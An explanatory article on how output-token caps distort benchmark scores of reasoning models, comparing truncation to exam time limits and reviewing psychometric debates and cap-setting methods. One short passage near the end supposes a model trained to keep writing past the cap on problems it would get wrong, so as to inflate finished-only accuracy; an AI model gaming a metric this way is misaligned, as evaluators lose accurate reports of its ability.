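# Separating time limits from ability when reasoning models are scored against output caps

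## What an output cap does, and how it resembles an exam's time limit

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it gives its final answer. It produces text in tokens, units of a few characters each, and its reasoning on one hard problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Because every token takes time and money to generate, they also set an output cap, which is a limit on the number of tokens in one response, including the reasoning.

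A response stops when it reaches the cap, even if it is unfinished, and most benchmarks then count it as wrong. The score therefore depends on both which problems the model can solve and how much output it needs to solve them. A time limit on an exam has the same effect, since students who run out of time lose marks on questions they might have solved. Researchers in educational testing call this speededness and have argued about it for about a century.

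### How a response runs out of tokens

A language model generates one token at a time, each based on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Normally the response ends when the model emits a special end marker. The software that runs the model also counts the tokens and stops generation if the count reaches the cap, even in mid-sentence. Programmers set the cap with a parameter such as max_tokens or max_output_tokens.

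The software also returns a stop reason, which in one widely used format is "stop" for a response that ended by itself and "length" for one that hit the cap. *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists "end_turn" and "max_tokens" for the same two events. A response is truncated if the cap stopped it before it was complete, and the truncation rate is the share of responses in a run that were truncated.

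A reasoning model's working and answer share one token limit. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* states that thinking tokens count toward the limit on Claude models. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that a response may run out of tokens before any visible text appears, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 at first. Because the working comes first, the answer is the part that gets cut off. Under a cap of 32,000 tokens, a model that reasons for 31,000 has 1,000 left for its answer, and one that needs 33,000 for reasoning has none. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal document labelling, reports seventeen responses that contained a reasoning trace, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens and gave no final answer.

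Scoring software then searches the text for an answer, often with a pattern such as "the number after a fixed marker". A truncated response usually contains no match, so it scores zero. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) make this an explicit rule in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, marking a response incorrect if the stop reason is "length" and no final answer has appeared.

A truncated response can still be marked correct, though. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, used an extractor that takes the last number in the text when it finds no marked answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 512 tokens for each of the 1,319 grade-school problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Only 37.4% of the responses finished. Of those, 99.0% were right, as were 31.8% of the truncated ones. Similarly, *GVS5H* (2026) reports that many programming runs that hit the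 cap already had a complete solution in their output or reasoning.

Changing the cap alone can greatly change a score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K several times, changing only the cap. At 8 tokens, every response hit the cap and accuracy was 0.08%. At 256 tokens, accuracy was 51.55%, with 59.2% of responses truncated; at 1,024 tokens, it was 93.18%, with 0.2% truncated. In a separate run, Verma switched on the model's reasoning mode under a 256-token cap. The reasoning used all 256 tokens every time, leaving a mean answer length of zero. Accuracy was 8.4%, presumably because the extractor picked numbers out of the working.

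Those caps are tiny by current standards. Larger caps reduce the problem but don't always remove it. When *GVS5H* raised the cap for the newer Qwen3.8-27B from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens, the model's coding score rose 3.2 points to 70.0.

A response can also lack an answer for reasons unrelated to the cap. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) separates responses that use up their allowance from those in which the model emits its end marker before closing its reasoning. A larger cap might help when the allowance runs out, but it can't help when the model ends the response early.

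### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and the other 20 responses hit the cap before giving an answer. All-items accuracy counts these truncated responses as wrong, so it is 60/100, or 60%. Finished-only accuracy excludes them, so it is 60/80, or 75%.

Neither figure measures what the model would have scored with ample tokens. That score could be anywhere from 60%, if it would have solved none of the 20 truncated questions, to 80%, if it would have solved them all. Using 75% as an estimate assumes that the model would solve truncated questions at the same rate as the rest, which is too generous if the hard questions are the ones that run long. A second model could have the same all-items accuracy by finishing all 100 responses and getting 60 right, but it would have no truncated responses that a larger cap might turn into correct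 answers.

Nie and colleagues write the relation in general form:

$$\text{accuracy} = F \cdot c + (1 - F) \cdot t$$

Here $F$ is the share of responses that finish under the cap, $c$ is the accuracy of finished responses, and $t$ is the accuracy of truncated ones. The example gives 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.60. Their own run at 512 tokens gives 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569, which matches the 56.9% they observed. The formula is true by arithmetic, so the match is not evidence for a theory. The formula is useful for checking whether a score changed because $F$ moved or because $c$ did. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split between completion and correctness, and adds a measure of verbosity.

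The gap between the two accuracies can be much wider than 15 points. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, on binary addition. Depending on the input format, 3% to 25% of responses were truncated and counted as wrong. The truncated responses clustered at intermediate problem sizes, where excluding them would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 points.

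### Speed, power and unfinished exams

Testing specialists distinguish two ideal types of test. A power test measures what someone can solve with ample time, using questions that vary in difficulty. A speed test measures how fast someone works, using questions so easy that anyone would eventually get them all right, so the score is in effect the number reached before time ran out. Harold Gulliksen formalised the distinction in 1950. Daniel Jurich writes in the opening chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020) that it is mostly theoretical. Most educational exams aim to measure power, but they have time limits because rooms and supervisors cost money, so their scores also partly reflect speed.

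Speededness is the extent to which a time limit changes test takers' performance. *Methods for Measuring Speededness* (Cintron, 2021) lists its forms as random guessing, large numbers of unanswered items and rushed work in general. An unanswered item is either not reached, meaning it came at the end of the test and the test taker had no time to start it, or omitted, meaning the test taker saw it and skipped it. On a paper test the examiner sees only blanks, so examiners conventionally treat a blank as omitted if any answer follows it and as not reached if none does. This convention is unreliable because students often skip a hard question, intending to come back to it, and then run out of time.

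In 1945, Davidson and Carroll tested whether time limits change how people rank on a test. Charles Spearman had thought in the 1920s that quick people were also able people, so a limit would lower everyone's score without changing the ranking, and the field accepted this for a while. Davidson and Carroll gave several tests with and without limits, recorded how long each person took to finish, and ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for the few underlying traits behind many scores. Untimed scores were associated with one factor and completion speed with another, unrelated one, while timed scores were associated with both. The 60% in the worked example likewise combines two quantities in one score.

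### The two-parameter model

Item response theory is the family of statistical models that testing organisations use to predict each answer from the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The two-parameter logistic model is a standard member of the family:

$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The subscript $i$ stands for a test taker and $j$ for an item. $X_{ij}$ is 1 if test taker $i$ answers item $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the probability of a correct answer. $\theta_i$ (theta) is the test taker's ability. The model is named for its two item parameters. Difficulty, $b_j$, is on the same scale as ability, and discrimination, $a_j$, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The constant $e$ is about 2.718.

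When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A test taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if $a_j$ is 1, and an 88% chance if $a_j$ is 2. For items that people can guess, designers often add a third parameter, a floor below which the probability never falls. According to *S2A3* (2026), the Duolingo English Test sets this floor at 0.25 for items where test takers judge whether a word is real.

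*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies the two-parameter model to language models, treating each one as a test taker. The estimates depend on local independence, the assumption that once ability and the item parameters are known, success on one item gives no further information about success on another.

The formula has no term for time. If a test taker runs out of time and the examiner enters a zero, the zero can only lower the estimate of the test taker's ability or raise the estimate of the item's difficulty. Cintron concludes that traditional item response theory is unsuited to speeded responses, because they depend on more than ability. The same objection applies to scoring a truncated response as zero.

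### Matching the exam to the benchmark

| Exam | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Tokens |
| Test taker | Model configuration |
| Not-reached item | Truncated response |
| Omitted item | Response that ends by itself without an answer |
| Power test | Run with a cap so high that it stops no useful work |
| Speededness | Effect of the cap on the scores |

Tokens are a reasonable stand-in for minutes. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, note that the length of a model's reasoning tracks human reaction times across cognitive tasks, although researchers dispute whether this reflects how the model computes or only how much it writes. Either way, the comparison works for scoring because tokens and minutes are both limited, and harder questions tend to use more of them.

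One set of model weights can behave like several different test takers. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K under a 512-token cap with its reasoning mode on, and 93.1% with the mode off. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a property of a stated configuration, consisting of the model, its solving procedure, the information and tools it has, the surrounding software and the token budget. In an exam, the budget would be part of the test's rules, and the remaining settings are best read as part of the test taker.

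### Four differences

An exam's time limit usually covers the whole paper, whereas an output cap applies to each question separately. A student who saves ten minutes on the easy items can use them on a hard one, and a student who gets stuck early may never reach the last page. Under an output cap, unused tokens do not carry over to later questions, and a long response to question 3 leaves no fewer tokens for question 40. The order of the questions therefore does not matter, and the cap does not create links between items that would break local independence. Some exams also limit each item separately. The Duolingo test, for example, allows 5 seconds for each real-word item and 20 seconds for each item that asks for a missing word.

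A student leaves a not-reached item blank because it is near the end and the student is slow, regardless of its content. A truncated response, by contrast, is an unfinished attempt at a question that was probably hard for the model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports truncation rates under a cap of 32,768 tokens that were below 1% for all eight models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the harder problems of AIME, an American contest for strong school students, the four reasoning models had rates of 6.8% to 11.4%. *GTA* (2026) found rates of 0.5% on the easy part of a benchmark of graph problems and 2.1% on the hard part. Because truncation is more common on harder questions, Guedes de Souza and Panisson warn that accuracy computed only on finished responses is biased upward.

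A model that runs out of tokens on a problem would not necessarily solve it with more. *Athanor* (2026), which describes AI agents that carry out research on training models, reports a model that used up a 16,384-token limit on 17.5% of its logic puzzles. When the limit was doubled, its score went from 63.4 to 63.0. The second measurement also used sampled decoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, but it gives no sign that many of the truncated answers were nearly finished. A truncated response also doesn't always mean that the model was working on the problem. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), 31 of 45,000 responses reached a cap of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those 31 ended in an exact repetition of the same passage or token. Such a loop is a fault in generation, and is weaker evidence of the question's difficulty than a long derivation is.

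Students know an exam's time limit and pace themselves. As time runs out, they speed up, skip items, and guess, and where wrong answers carry no penalty, they have good reason to leave nothing blank. As Jurich's chapter in Margolis and Feinberg explains, a high-stakes exam can therefore have nearly every item answered and still be badly speeded, because the time pressure produces wrong answers instead of blanks. A model's output cap is normally set in the surrounding software and isn't mentioned in the prompt, so the model works as it would without a cap until generation stops. The cap's effect is easier to detect than an exam's time pressure because it appears as truncated responses, which an evaluator can count using the stop reasons.

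There are exceptions. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives Claude a running countdown of the tokens left for a whole task, so that it can finish in time. The countdown is advisory, and max_tokens remains the enforced limit. A budget written into the prompt is weaker still. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that such an instruction could not reliably hold a model to the requested length. Either device makes the model more like a student taking a timed exam, so an evaluator who uses one can no longer assume that time pressure did not affect the finished responses.

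Lastly, unlike a student, a model can retake the same test with a larger cap as if for the first time. Ruch and Koerth tried to get around this problem with human test-takers in 1923. They had 122 people start an army intelligence test in black pencil, switch to blue when the standard time ran out, and finish in red with no limit. Scores at the standard time correlated at 0.945 with untimed scores, which seemed to show that the limit hardly mattered. Davidson and Carroll objected that the untimed score included the timed one, so the two were bound to correlate. A model doesn't remember an earlier run unless someone puts it in the prompt, so *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) could test its models on every question from scratch under each of five caps, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

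Such reruns do not always reproduce the first response. If the software samples each token at random, the second response may differ, and an answer may change from wrong to right by luck. If it always takes the most likely token, the second response should in principle match the first and continue past the old cap, although Verma found that changing one component of the software altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Testing a smaller cap does not require a rerun, because an evaluator can cut stored responses short and score them again. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* did this at 32,768 tokens and found that one of its three models would have lost 2 correct answers, another 5, and the third none. To find out what a larger cap would have recovered, the evaluator has to run the model again.

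## Deciding which ability the score should measure

Whether that second run is worth doing depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A benchmark score can measure what a model solves with ample tokens or what it solves within a stated budget, and some evaluators need both. A truncated response counts as missing information under the first measure and as a failure under the second. Testing specialists have faced the same choice with students who do not reach the last page of an exam, and two pairs of them debated it in 2018.

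### Ability in infinite time

The classic definition of ability when time is ample comes from Thurstone's *Ability, motivation, and speed* (1937), which defines a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have a 50% chance of completing a task in infinite time. The two-parameter model uses the same 50% point, but Thurstone also specified the time allowed. On his account, motivation changes how fast someone works but not how hard a problem they can eventually solve. He had already criticized short timed tests in the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, where he wrote that tests in which "the candidate races against time for a few minutes" do not adequately measure deliberative minds.

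No examiner can offer infinite time, so nobody can apply the definition literally. It also rates a person who solves a problem in a month as highly as one who solves it in a minute. That suits some purposes, but not a job where the answer is due within hours.

### Why the order of test takers can depend on speed

Most people make more mistakes when they hurry, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The speed–ability trade-off is the same pattern measured on the ability scale of item response theory. It is the change in the ability a single test taker shows when they work faster or slower. A test taker's effective ability is the ability they show at the speed they actually work.

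On a graph with speed along the bottom and effective ability up the side, each person's trade-off is a curve that usually slopes downward. Some curves are steeper than others, so they can cross. Here are three invented test takers at three speeds:

| Speed demanded | Ines | Jonas | Kemal | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Ines, Jonas, Kemal |
| Medium | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Jonas, Kemal, Ines |
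| Fast | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Kemal, Jonas, Ines |

Ines's curve is steep and Kemal's is nearly flat. On an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, Ines has a 73% chance of success at the slow speed and a 12% chance at the fast one, while Kemal drops only from 50% to 43%. Each of them ranks first at one speed, so nobody can say who is ablest until the examiner states a speed. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, draw three hypothetical curves of this kind. They conclude that raising the speed can change which attribute a test measures, as well as lowering everybody's level.

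It is less clear how often real curves cross. In *Controlling individuals' time spent on task in speeded performance measures*, Goldhammer and Kröhne (2014) gave 205 high-school students a figure-discrimination task and a word-recognition task, once without a time limit and several times with a sound signalling them to respond immediately. When the sound came earlier, the students' abilities fell and varied less. Abilities correlated highly between the timed conditions, but only weakly between the timed and untimed conditions. Crossing curves could explain the weak correlations, but so could differences in how long students chose to take in the untimed condition, and the correlations rose when the researchers adjusted for those choices. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an untimed test leaves speed uncontrolled than that the students' rank order changes from one time limit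 to the next.

The more able students in a class may also be the faster ones, even if every student would do worse by hurrying. An examiner therefore can't use the correlation between speed and ability across the class to predict how one slow student would have done at a faster pace.

### Target speed and target ability

Tijmstra and Bolsinova apply the trade-off to not-reached items in speeded power tests, which are power tests whose time limit forces some people to work faster than suits them. They report that fifth-graders did not reach 10.5% of the items in one German reading test, so such items are common enough to matter.

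Tijmstra and Bolsinova would make the time limit part of the definition of the ability being measured. The target speed is the pace the exam requires, for example the pace at which a test taker has a 90% chance of finishing in time. The target ability is the effective ability the person would show at that pace. An examiner could instead treat the limit as an obstacle to measuring unhurried ability, but Tijmstra and Bolsinova object that a timed exam is badly matched to that aim and distorts the scores of exactly those students who follow the instructions and speed up.

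Definitions of target ability vary. Mutak (2024), in *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test*, cites one that treats it as the hypothetical maximum a person could reach, which is closer to Thurstone's definition. A broader definition covers both uses by treating target ability as the ability the evaluator intends to measure at a stated speed or token budget. That budget may be as large as the test taker can use.

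To put this into the two-parameter model, Tijmstra and Bolsinova add a term for speed:

$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i^* + h_i(\tau^* - \tau_i) - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the target ability of test taker $i$, $\tau_i$ is that person's working speed, and $\tau^*$ is the target speed. The function $h_i$ converts a loss of speed into a gain in ability. It is zero at the target speed, never falls as the person slows down, and may differ from person to person. Speed is on a logarithmic scale, so someone 0.2 below the target takes about 22% longer per item. If $h_i$ is 1.65 times the gap in speed, that person gains 0.33 units of ability, which raises a 50% chance of answering an item of discrimination 1 correctly to 58%.

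Their example has three respondents, A, B and C, with identical trade-off curves and an exam of 20 equally hard items. A works at the target speed and finishes. B and C both start at a slower, more comfortable pace and have used 90% of the time after nine items. B then rushes through the remaining eleven. C keeps the same pace, completes one more item and leaves ten blank.

In an invented example, A, B and C each get 60% of items right at the target speed, 90% at a comfortable pace and 15% in a rush. A can expect 12 correct answers, or 60%. B can expect 9.75, or 49%. C can expect 9, which is 90% of the items reached but 45% of the whole exam. All three have the same ability at the target speed, so each should score 60%.

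If the examiner ignores the blanks, C gets 90% and B gets 49%, although they worked identically for nine items and B then followed the instructions. Scoring the blanks as wrong lowers C's score to 45%, close to B's. C's score should come down, but not that far. If the success rate at the target speed had been 40%, the same zeros would have left C's score too high. The size of the correction depends on how many items are blank, not on how much C gained by working slowly.

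### How large the errors were in simulation

Tijmstra and Bolsinova then simulated an exam of 40 items with a limit of 1,200 seconds and 5,000 test takers. Half worked at the target speed and half more slowly. The eight conditions combined two shares of missing answers (about 10% or 5% of the whole sample), two strengths of the trade-off between speed and ability, and two assumptions about whether the slow workers also had lower target ability. The strong trade-off, a gain of 3.3 units of ability per unit of speed given up, came from an experiment with simple tasks and strict limits. The weak one was half that, a guess at the trade-off in ordinary exams.

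For each condition, they generated 1,000 data sets and estimated ability in three ways: ignoring the blanks, scoring them as zero, and using the number of completed items as an extra predictor. The table gives the average error for the slow workers, on a scale where target ability has a standard deviation of 1.

| Missing answers | Slow workers less able? | Trade-off | Blanks ignored | Completed items as predictor | Blanks scored zero |
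|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | Strong | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 10% | No | Weak | 0.19 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| 10% | Yes | Strong | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Yes | Weak | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5% | No | Strong | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5% | No | Weak | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| 5% | Yes | Strong | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 5% | Yes | Weak | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Test takers who worked at the target speed had errors of the same size in the opposite direction, because the estimation fixes the overall average at zero. Using completed items as a predictor gave better estimates than ignoring the blanks only in the three conditions where faster workers also displayed clearly higher ability. In the other conditions, it did no better or moved the estimates further from the target.

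Scoring blanks as zeros gave the smallest average error in every condition, but positive and negative errors can cancel in an average. In the two conditions with a weak trade-off and no difference in target ability, the typical size of a slow worker's error was slightly larger with zeros than with the blanks ignored (0.28 against 0.25, and 0.18 against 0.16). A run of zeros lowers an able student's score more than a weak student's, because the weak student would have missed many of those items anyway.

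The direction of the main result follows from how the target is defined. If working slowly raises displayed ability, and the target is ability at a faster pace, then a method that accurately recovers displayed ability must overestimate the target. The simulation estimates by how much, given an assumed strength for the trade-off between speed and ability. An examiner can't use it to decide whether the target was the right one.

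As remedies, Tijmstra and Bolsinova suggest giving enough time that nobody has to hurry, setting a time limit for each item, or telling test takers beforehand that blanks score zero and letting them choose their own pace. An output cap already limits each item. But the model usually isn't told about the cap, so nothing leads it to work at the target speed, and it behaves like respondent C on every long problem.

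### The reply: speed as a separate result

Pohl and von Davier (2018) answered in a commentary under the same title. They welcomed the attention to what a test should measure but disagreed about where the bias comes from. The simulated data have two dimensions, ability and speed, and the analysis fits only ability. For a straight-line trade-off with slope $\gamma_i$ (gamma), they write the expected estimate as:

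$$E(\hat{\theta}_i) = \theta_i^* + \gamma_i(\tau^* - \tau_i)$$

The error is zero only for someone who works at exactly the target speed or whose ability does not depend on speed. The formula does not include missing answers. A person who works faster than the target gets an estimate that is too low, and a rule for scoring blanks cannot correct it because that person leaves none. Such people are common. In data that Pohl and von Davier cite, up to 70% of the test takers who answered everything finished some time before the limit.

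Many blanks are not caused by slow work. In low-stakes assessments, where results have no consequences for the student, quitting accounts for up to 90% of not-reached items by one estimate. *Using Response Times for Modeling Missing Responses in Large-Scale Assessments* (Ulitzsch, 2019) defines quitting as stopping before the time limit with items still unanswered, and uses response times to distinguish it from running out of time. A correction for slow work makes no sense for students who quit.

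Pohl and von Davier also point to earlier simulations in which scoring blanks as wrong gave badly biased estimates. Those results count less against this scoring than they seem to because, as Tijmstra and Bolsinova had noted, the studies compared the estimates with the ability people displayed on the items they reached. Pohl and von Davier's other objection is harder to answer. Scoring blanks as wrong adjusts only the scores of people with blanks, so the exam measures different things for students who finished and students who did not.

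They propose reporting a profile of effective ability, effective speed and test endurance. In Ulitzsch's model, endurance determines when in the test a person is most likely to quit. Anyone who needs a single number can combine the three using stated weights that are the same for everybody. The weights can be chosen by how well the result predicts a later outcome or by an explicit argument about what matters. Pohl and von Davier add that effective ability may be closer to real life than ability at an imposed speed, because people outside exams mostly choose their own pace.

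In 2021 Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier took this approach to PISA, an international survey of school students, in the journal *Science*. They used computer logs to separate accuracy, speed and the tendency to answer items at all. According to Freie Universität Berlin's summary, *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021), students in some countries work carefully and answer fewer questions, while students in others finish quickly and make more mistakes. The ranking of countries can therefore change with the weight each aspect receives, and readers can't see those weights in a ranking by one score. The study doesn't establish how the careful students would have done in a hurry, so it doesn't measure whether the curves cross.

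Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, objects that if skipped items do little harm to the ability score, countries could game the system by telling students to skip whatever they do not know. Robitzsch reanalysed PISA's 2018 mathematics data for 45 countries. In most of them, counting missing answers as wrong fitted the data better than a model in which they carry no information beyond a student's ability and general tendency to respond. Switching from counting them as wrong to ignoring them moved a country's mean by 3 points on average, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. This small shift could reorder countries as close as Germany and Czechia, whose official means were half a point apart.

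### When speed belongs in the score

Neither side of the exchange settles whether speed matters for a given purpose. Powers and Swinton (1976), in *Relevant and Irrelevant Speededness*, studied this question for the Graduate Record Examinations, an American admissions test for postgraduate study. Speededness is relevant if working fast is part of the ability being tested, and irrelevant if it only distorts the score. They factor-analysed the responses of 8,000 candidates to three timed sections. Only 23.8% attempted the last item of the quantitative section, compared with 46.9% for verbal reasoning and 70.9% for passage comprehension. They concluded that speed was relevant to quantitative ability but not to understanding connected prose.

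Their method detects whether quick candidates also tend to be able ones. It can't establish that a graduate school should care about speed, and they acknowledged that it fails when candidates scan the test and skip the hard items. Checking scores against a later outcome is more direct. *The Factorial Composition and Validity of Differently Speeded Tests* (Myers, 1952) reports that the figure-classification test that best predicted grades at the US Naval Academy was a moderately speeded one that about 70% of candidates could finish. Goldhammer (2021) reports that timed scores on basic reading skills predicted students' reading comprehension better than untimed scores did. So ample time does not necessarily make a test more valid, even when the outcome being predicted is comprehension.

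A fixed budget is the right choice for a benchmark when the question is about cost or deployment. Suppose a company will run a model with at most 16,000 tokens per query. The company can't use an answer that would have arrived at token 20,000, so zero is an accurate score for it. In the exam, zeros were a crude substitute for how C would have done at another pace, but the company doesn't need to know how the model would do under another limit, because its users will meet the same cutoff.

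This holds only if the test uses the configuration that the company will deploy. Qwen3-8B's scores under a 512-token cap with its reasoning mode on and off are both correct, but only the higher one, with the mode off, describes what a sensible user could get from that model for 512 tokens. Pohl and von Davier's point about fast workers also applies. A model that stops after 2,000 tokens under a cap of 32,000 might score higher at a higher effort setting. Models can work at different speeds under the same cap, so an evaluator who wants to measure ability at a given budget should try several settings and report the best one that fits, or say that the score is for the default setting.

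An ample token budget is the right choice when the evaluator wants to know what a model could do. The clearest case is a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model could give substantial help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Attackers can set their own caps and pay for more tokens, so scoring truncated responses as failures makes the model look less dangerous than it may be. The evaluator should raise the cap until it no longer cuts off useful work, and report any response that is still truncated as unresolved.

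The evaluator still has to decide how large an "ample" budget is. Tijmstra and Bolsinova offer a practical version of Thurstone's definition, in which a person has enough time once slowing down further brings no gain in ability. The equivalent for a model is the budget beyond which its score stops rising. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can run, the result is a lower bound, and any safety claim based on it should include the budget.

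A public leaderboard serves readers with both kinds of question, so it should report both scores. A profile is a good way to do so, but it should leave out endurance in Ulitzsch's sense, because a model can't tire between question 1 and question 100 when the benchmark runs each question separately. The profile can instead report the share of responses that fail for reasons other than length, such as an early end marker or a repeating loop.

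Robitzsch's objection also affects how the profile should report accuracy. If the figure covered only finished responses, a developer could raise it by training a model to keep writing past the cap on problems it would probably get wrong. Dividing the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, under a cap that cuts off almost no responses, removes that incentive.

### Measuring the trade-off in a model

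An ordinary exam shows only one point on $h_i$, the function that links one person's speed to that person's ability, because each student works through the items once, at a pace the models treat as constant. Comparing fast students with slow ones does not supply the other points, because those students also differ in ability. *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (2022) found that response time was typically a weak predictor of accuracy when people chose their own pace.

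Researchers can get more data points by testing the same people under several time limits, but the limits may change more than people's pace. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* lists lower motivation, more anxiety and more guessing among the possible effects of time pressure. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* notes that a time limit on a reasoning test can also exaggerate the link between quickness and ability. An output cap would likewise exaggerate the correlation between brevity and accuracy, because responses that exceed the cap are scored as wrong.

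With a model, the evaluator can repeat the whole test from scratch at as many budgets as the money allows. If $\theta_i(B)$ is the ability that model $i$ shows at budget $B$, and $B^*$ is the target budget, the quantity missing from the exam is a simple difference:

$$h_i(B) = \theta_i(B) - \theta_i(B^*)$$

In Verma's runs, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 51.55% with a cap of 256 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. If every item had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, these accuracies would put the model's ability 2.55 units higher at the larger cap. With ability at the smaller cap as the target, $h_i$ at 1,024 tokens would be 2.55.

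That figure describes the effect of stopping the model later, since the model worked the same way under both caps. A student who hurries works differently, and the closer equivalent is to change the model's effort setting or tell it the budget, then measure accuracy and length again. For the same model, this can give a different curve from changing the cap alone. For a buyer who can choose the settings, the model's ability at a given budget is the highest accuracy on any of these curves at that budget.

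## Choosing a cap and checking whether it affects the scores

A company that can use only 16,000 tokens per query already has a cap and wants to know how much of a score depends on it. An evaluator measuring what a model can do with ample tokens has to choose a cap, then show that it cut off little useful work. Both can run a pilot, look at how long the responses are, set the cap, record why each response stopped in the full run, and test whether truncation changes the result.

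### Running the pilot

The pilot is a small run with the highest cap the evaluator's budget allows. Verma recommends using questions that will not count toward the final score, so that nobody can pick a cap because it makes a model look better. The sample should include both hard and easy questions. Each model needs its own pilot, with the same settings as in the full run.

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who invented things such as the radio and the telephone, with a cap of 1,500 tokens for every model. GLM-5.1 completed only about 23% of its answers and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80%, because their reasoning used up the tokens. The researchers switched off reasoning for both models, doubled MiniMax's cap and ran the questions again, which raised completion to about 95% and 99% respectively. However, the new results describe the two models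 without reasoning, so an evaluator who wants to measure the reasoning has to raise the cap instead. The researchers advise a brief completion check for each model before any large run.

A small pilot can miss truncation entirely. If the true truncation rate is 4%, a random pilot of 30 responses has a 29% chance of containing no truncated responses. With 100 responses, the chance is about 2%. As a rule of thumb, a pilot of $n$ responses with no truncation is compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/n$, so it takes about 300 untruncated responses to show that the rate is below 1%. The responses should come from different questions, because repeated attempts at one question tend to have similar lengths.

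### Reading the response lengths

The average length says little about truncation, which depends on the longest responses. A convenient model for such data is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. The share of responses that exceed a cap $C$ is then:

$$P(L > C) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln C - \ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length a response would have without a cap, $m$ is the median of those lengths, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their logs. $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With $\sigma = 0.8$, about two thirds of responses would be between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median length.

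Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of question. Responses have a median length of 6,000 tokens for nine tenths of the questions and 20,000 tokens for the rest. For the questions with shorter responses, a cap of 32,768 tokens is 2.12 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, and 1.7% of responses exceed it. For those with longer responses, the cap is only 0.62 standard deviations above the median, and about 27% exceed it.

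| Cap | Truncated, median 6,000 | Truncated, median 20,000 | Truncated, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1.7% | 27% | 4.2% |
| 65,536 | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| 131,072 | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The cap cuts off more than a quarter of the model's responses to the long questions, although the overall rate is only 4%. The long questions are probably also the hard ones, which determine the ranking on a benchmark where every strong model solves the easy questions. Doubling the cap brings the overall rate below 1% but still cuts off 7% of responses to the long questions. A small increase would achieve little, because under the 32,768-token cap, the truncated responses to the long questions would have needed about 26,000 more tokens on average.

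The evaluator should report the truncation rate separately for easy and hard questions. They can group questions by, for example, the benchmark's difficulty labels, the median output lengths in the pilot, or other models' success rates. Grouping by the tested model's score in the capped run would be circular, because truncation lowers that score.

Real response lengths can also depart from the lognormal shape. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that a small model, Nemotron-4B, gave responses to hard problems that fell into two groups by length. Of the responses that finished in under 2,000 tokens, 88% were correct, compared with 0.6% of those that ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. One lognormal curve can't describe both groups, so an evaluator should plot the lengths before fitting anything. If the pilot's cap truncated some responses, their full lengths are unknown, and the evaluator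 needs a censored-length model to estimate the rest of the curve.

### Setting the cap

Verma's rule is to choose the smallest cap at which truncation is acceptably low and accuracy is within a stated tolerance of its plateau, then confirm the choice on a separate set of questions. For Qwen3-8B on grade-school problems, raising the cap from 256 to 512 tokens cut the truncation rate from 59.2% to 3.0% and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 92.0%. Raising it to 1,024 tokens added another 1.1 points. An evaluator who accepts a two-point gap could stop at 512, while one who accepts only one point would need 1,024. Neither cap applies to the same model's reasoning mode, which used up the 256-token cap before starting an answer.

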